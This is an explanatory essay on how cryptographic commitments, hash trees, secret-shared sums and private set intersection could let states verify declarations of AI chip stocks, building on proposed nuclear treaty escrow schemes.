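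Suppose the hyperscaler in Norway wants to commit to the record "Site 14: 5,000 H100s". It picks a long random number, joins it to the record, runs both through the hash function and gives the verifier only the resulting hash. A year later, it opens the commitment by sending the verifier the record and the random number. The verifier runs them through the same function and checks that the hashes match. If the hyperscaler had changed 5,000 to 4,000, the hashes wouldn't match, and it would have no practical way to find another random number that made them match.

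The random number is necessary because there are few plausible chip counts. Without it, a rival could hash "Site 14: 1 H100", "Site 14: 2 H100s" and so on until it found a match, and a computer could make a million guesses in less than a second. Edward Felten, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described this weakness in a 2012 FTC blog post, using the example of Social Security numbers. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a laptop can hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. A random number of 256 bits has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to guess. The hyperscaler has to keep this number secret, and if it loses the number, it can't open the commitment.

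### One hash for 400 sites

A hash tree would let a state with 400 AI chip sites reveal the records for one site at a time. If the state instead hashed all its records together, it would have to reveal all of them or none.

The state first makes a separate commitment for each site, each with its own random number. It adds 112 dummy entries, which are commitments to "no site", to bring the total to 512. It then joins the entries in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 256 hashes, and repeats the process until only one hash is left. The state hands over only this last hash, called the root, which commits it to all 512 entries.

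To open site 137, the state sends the site's record, its random number and nine hashes, one for each round of pairing. The verifier hashes the record and the random number to get the site's entry, joins this to the first of the nine hashes, and hashes the pair. It then does the same with the result and each remaining hash in turn. The final result should match the root the verifier received at the start, but it won't if the state has altered even one digit of the record.

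| Step | What the verifier receives | What it learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The root | That the state has fixed a declaration | All 400 records and the number of sites |
| Opening site 137 | One record, one random number, nine hashes | The site's address and chips, and that the tree has 512 places | The other 399 records, and which of the other 511 places are dummies |

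The dummies work only if each has its own random number, since otherwise they would all have the same hash and the verifier would recognise it. The state should also shuffle the entries. If it sorted them by size, the position of site 137 would show how many sites were larger.

### An escrow for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a tree like this, designed for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but that would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. With the escrow, North Korea could commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it piece by piece as the talks progressed. A 2005 study by the US National Academies had already suggested using cryptography for this, and *Cryptographic Escrow of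 Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored it for warheads.

The 2019 design matches each position in the tree to a location on the map. Its grid over North Korea has 151,200 points roughly a mile apart, although Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 sites. Each point has its own entry, which is a commitment either to the details of a site or to nothing. Opening one point takes 18 further hashes. An equally fine grid over China would have about eight million points, and opening one would take 24 hashes, still less than a kilobyte of data.

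Each site's record also has layers. The outer layer contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer to show that it had listed a site, and keep the quantities sealed until just before an inspection. For chips, the outer layer could give a site's address, the next layer the number of chips of each type, and the innermost layer their serial numbers.

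The outer layer includes two random numbers. North Korea picks one to prevent guessing, and the inspectors supply the other. North Korea could not have known the inspectors' number in advance, so including it proves that the commitment is recent.

If American intelligence suspected a site that North Korea had not yet revealed, the United States would send the site's coordinates, and North Korea would prove whether its sealed list included them. If it did, inspectors would visit the site when its turn came. If it didn't, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to show that nothing prohibited was happening there. The grid's main advantage is that a state can easily prove that a site is not on its list. With a shuffled list of 512 entries, a state could easily prove that it had declared a site, but to prove that it hadn't, it would have to open every entry or use a more elaborate proof.

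The scheme also requires North Korea not to move weapons between sites, and Philippe and colleagues suggest that satellites could watch for such movements. Satellites would be much less useful for tracking chips, which travel in ordinary lorries. Sealed serial numbers would help, because if a state filled a half-empty data hall with chips from elsewhere before an inspection, their serial numbers would not match the list it had committed to months earlier and could no longer change.

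Chip stocks change often, so a state would need to make a new commitment regularly, perhaps every 90 days. Philippe and colleagues propose that the state sign each new commitment and include a hash of the previous one. This links the commitments in a chain, so the state can't later deny or replace an old one.

### Adding up numbers that nobody shows

Sometimes the parties need only a total. Suppose three firms hold 120,000, 300,000 and 80,000 chips and want to publish the sum without showing one another their own figures. Each splits its number into three random shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. They use arithmetic that wraps around at one million, so 999,999 plus one is zero.

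| | Share for firm A | Share for firm B | Share for firm C | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (120,000) | 417,203 | 881,554 | 821,243 | 120,000 |
| Firm B (300,000) | 650,118 | 73,902 | 575,980 | 300,000 |
| Firm C (80,000) | 238,467 | 905,316 | 936,217 | 80,000 |
| Published subtotal | 305,788 | 860,772 | 333,440 | **500,000** |

Firm A adds up the three shares it holds, which are the numbers in its column, and publishes the subtotal, 305,788. Firms B and C do the same. The three subtotals add up to 1,500,000, which appears on the six-digit counter as 500,000, the true total. Firm A has seen only one of firm B's three shares, 650,118, along with the subtotals from firms B and C, each of which mixes shares from all three firms. It can learn no more about firm B from these than from the total alone. In practice the firms would use a much longer counter, because a true total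 of 1,500,000 would also appear as 500,000 on this one.

Each firm can still subtract its own figure from the total, as it could if a custodian published the total. With three firms, any two that share their figures can work out the third's exactly, so the method is safer with 30.

Employers in Boston have used a version of this since 2015 to measure pay gaps. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* recounts that, at first, no third party would risk receiving the raw salary data. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains how the system works without giving any third party that data. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals. It sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to a separate party, which adds them up across all the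 companies. The university then subtracts that sum from the combined masked totals to get the true totals, without seeing any company's figures. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations supplied data on 125,000 employees in the latest round. Massachusetts has chosen the university to build a statewide platform under a new pay law.

There is some evidence that this kind of protection persuades firms to take part. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson) describes a similar system that Estonian technology companies began using in 2011 to pool figures such as their profits and labour costs. The leaders of competing companies sat on the board that would otherwise have seen the data. About half of the dozen companies that answered a survey said they had submitted their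 figures because of the security measures. The sample was very small, and the companies wanted the resulting statistics for themselves. They also had to trust the operators more than the theory requires, since a single administrator had set up all three of the supposedly independent servers.

The Boston system depends on the university and the other party not pooling what they hold. Lapets and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption when neither has a reason to cheat. For the United States and China, it would be safer for each government to hold one of the shares itself, as the firms do in the example, because neither would help expose its own figures.

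Errors are a bigger problem because nobody sees the individual figures. A single mistake can spoil the total, and Lapets and colleagues found that the organisers often can't correct it. If firm B typed 3,000,000 instead of 300,000, the other two firms might notice that the total was absurd, but they probably wouldn't notice if it deliberately entered 250,000.

A firm could also commit to 300,000 chips and then enter 250,000 in the sum. A zero-knowledge proof could prevent this. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines these proofs with a chain of commitments for each warhead, so a state can show that its sealed records comply with a treaty's limits. A state could similarly prove, without opening any of its 512 sealed chip entries, that they total no more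 than an agreed ceiling.

### Committing before there is a treaty

A state can publish a root without a treaty or even a negotiating partner. Philippe and colleagues imagine North Korean diplomats arriving at the first meeting with a single hash on a piece of paper. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes a case study in which a state limits its land-based missiles without any treaty. The state makes a cryptographically protected declaration, uses public random numbers to choose some of its silos, and lets satellites confirm that they are empty. A similar scheme for chips would still need inspectors, because satellite images can't show whether a rack is empty.

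Early commitment would be especially useful for chips because the evidence about them disappears quickly. If a hyperscaler committed to its asset register at the end of 2026 and a treaty followed in 2029, the company could open the old entries to inspectors, who could ask what had happened to each chip since. If no treaty followed, the company would never have to reveal anything. The hashing costs almost nothing. A government would find it harder to get the figures from its companies, and the United States has so far failed to require companies to provide them.

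A state that expects a treaty might lie in its early commitment too, but it would have to choose the lie before it knew what the treaty would limit or what outsiders would later find out. Iraq and Syria revised their declarations as inspectors uncovered more, so each new version could fit the latest evidence. A state with a sealed list could still file corrections, but the original would remain on record, and once the state opened the entries, anyone could see which had changed. The false figure would have to stay consistent with years of sales records, satellite images and defectors' accounts, which makes lying riskier, especially about chips the state did not make itself.

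Commitments also prevent the United States and China from adjusting their figures after seeing each other's, as long as both hand over their roots before either opens anything. China could still read the American figures and then refuse to open its own, so the two would do better to take turns opening a few sites at a time.

A state could get around this by preparing several commitments, some true and some false, and later opening whichever suited it. So the only commitment that counts for each period should be a single signed root that the state has delivered to the other side. No one can force a state to open a commitment, either. It might say it had lost the random numbers, which would leave the verifier suspicious but unable to use the hash to check the declaration.

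### Lies, gaps and leaks

Cryptographic commitments work just as well on false records. If a hyperscaler commits to a figure of 15,000 chips when it has 20,000, the hashes will still match when it reveals the entry. Only an inspection or someone else's records can show that the figure was wrong.

Omitted sites are even harder to find, because they leave no trace in the tree. On a grid, a secret data centre looks like the millions of empty points around it until somebody challenges its coordinates. The verifier would still need satellites, sales records or informants to know where to look. The commitment helps only once the verifier has found a site, by preventing the state from claiming that the site had been on its list all along.

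Each opening also reveals a little about the entries that stay closed. Suppose inspectors open 45 of the 512 places in the earlier example, chosen at random, and find 35 sites and ten dummies. They can estimate that the country has 35/45 × 512, or about 398 sites, give or take about 60. If the 35 sites average 3,000 chips each, the national total is probably around 1.2 million. The state added the dummies to hide the number of sites, but one round of inspections has mostly revealed it. This matters less if the state has already agreed to publish its chip total.

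Challenges can leak more, because a rival that suspects 50 buildings of housing intelligence agencies' computers could challenge all 50 and learn which ones the state had listed as chip sites. A treaty could limit each side to a few challenges a year, but that would also limit the search for undeclared sites. In places such as northern Virginia, several data centres may share one grid point, so a state that opened that point for one site would also reveal the others, unless it used a finer grid.

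A state that reused its random numbers every quarter could also reveal which parts of its stock were changing. Each opened site comes with nine hashes, which cover the other 511 entries in groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. If the state opened the same site every quarter, a rival could compare the hashes and see which of the nine groups had changed. The state can prevent this by choosing new random numbers for every entry each quarter.

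Hash functions can also become insecure as researchers find new attacks. Felten's 2012 post used one called SHA-1, and by 2017 researchers had produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. With such a function, a state could prepare a true list and a false one with the same root and decide later which to open. Recovering a sealed record from its hash is much harder, and Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful attack of that kind on the functions that the US standards agency recommends. They suggest combining two functions, so that the commitment stays secure if either one does. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* pairs an American function with a Russian one. An American–Chinese agreement could pair an American function with China's national standard, SM3, so that neither government would have to trust a function designed by the other.

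### Designs for AI chips

Recent work has applied commitments mainly to what AI chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the operator's declared work and the rules without showing the data to the verifier. An optical splitter copies everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can check that only hashes leave. The design is for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

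They leave undeclared computing outside their scope. Their devices could help show that a declared cluster had done only what its owner said, but they wouldn't reveal 5,000 chips in another building. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a larger system based on the same principle. It too relies on guards and inspections to ensure that nobody has bypassed the devices.

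Sealing a list of chips should be much easier than sealing a record of everything they do. A national register lists perhaps a few hundred large sites and changes every few months, whereas a data centre's traffic is millions of packets a second. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, which would include the models themselves. They note that the same confidentiality technologies could protect both. A 2025 UN brief suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both, because sophisticated verification features built into chips would take a few years to develop and install.

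Other proposals would record chips from manufacture onward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a central, tamper-resistant database of serial numbers, owners and transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chip registries as feasible in the near term. It also mentions a plan to use a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are linked by hashes. Such a registry would make old entries hard to alter, but whoever ran it could read them unless the parties submitted commitments instead of plain records.

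Commitments alone can't match one party's serial numbers against another's, because each party's random numbers give the same chip a different hash. Without the random numbers, the serial numbers would be easy to guess. If serial numbers had 13 digits, a machine testing ten billion hashes a second could try them all in about 17 minutes.

A technique called private set intersection avoids both problems. The United States would scramble Nvidia's list of serial numbers with a secret key, and China would scramble its register with another. They would then swap lists, and each would scramble the other's list again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a chip on both lists ends up with the same code. Neither side can read the rest of the other's list.

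If the two governments shuffled the lists and released only the number of matches, the United States could learn how many of the chips Nvidia had sold to customers outside China were now in China, without learning which ones or who had supplied them. That might make it easier for China to declare smuggled chips. But China could also leave those chips off its register, and they would then not be counted.
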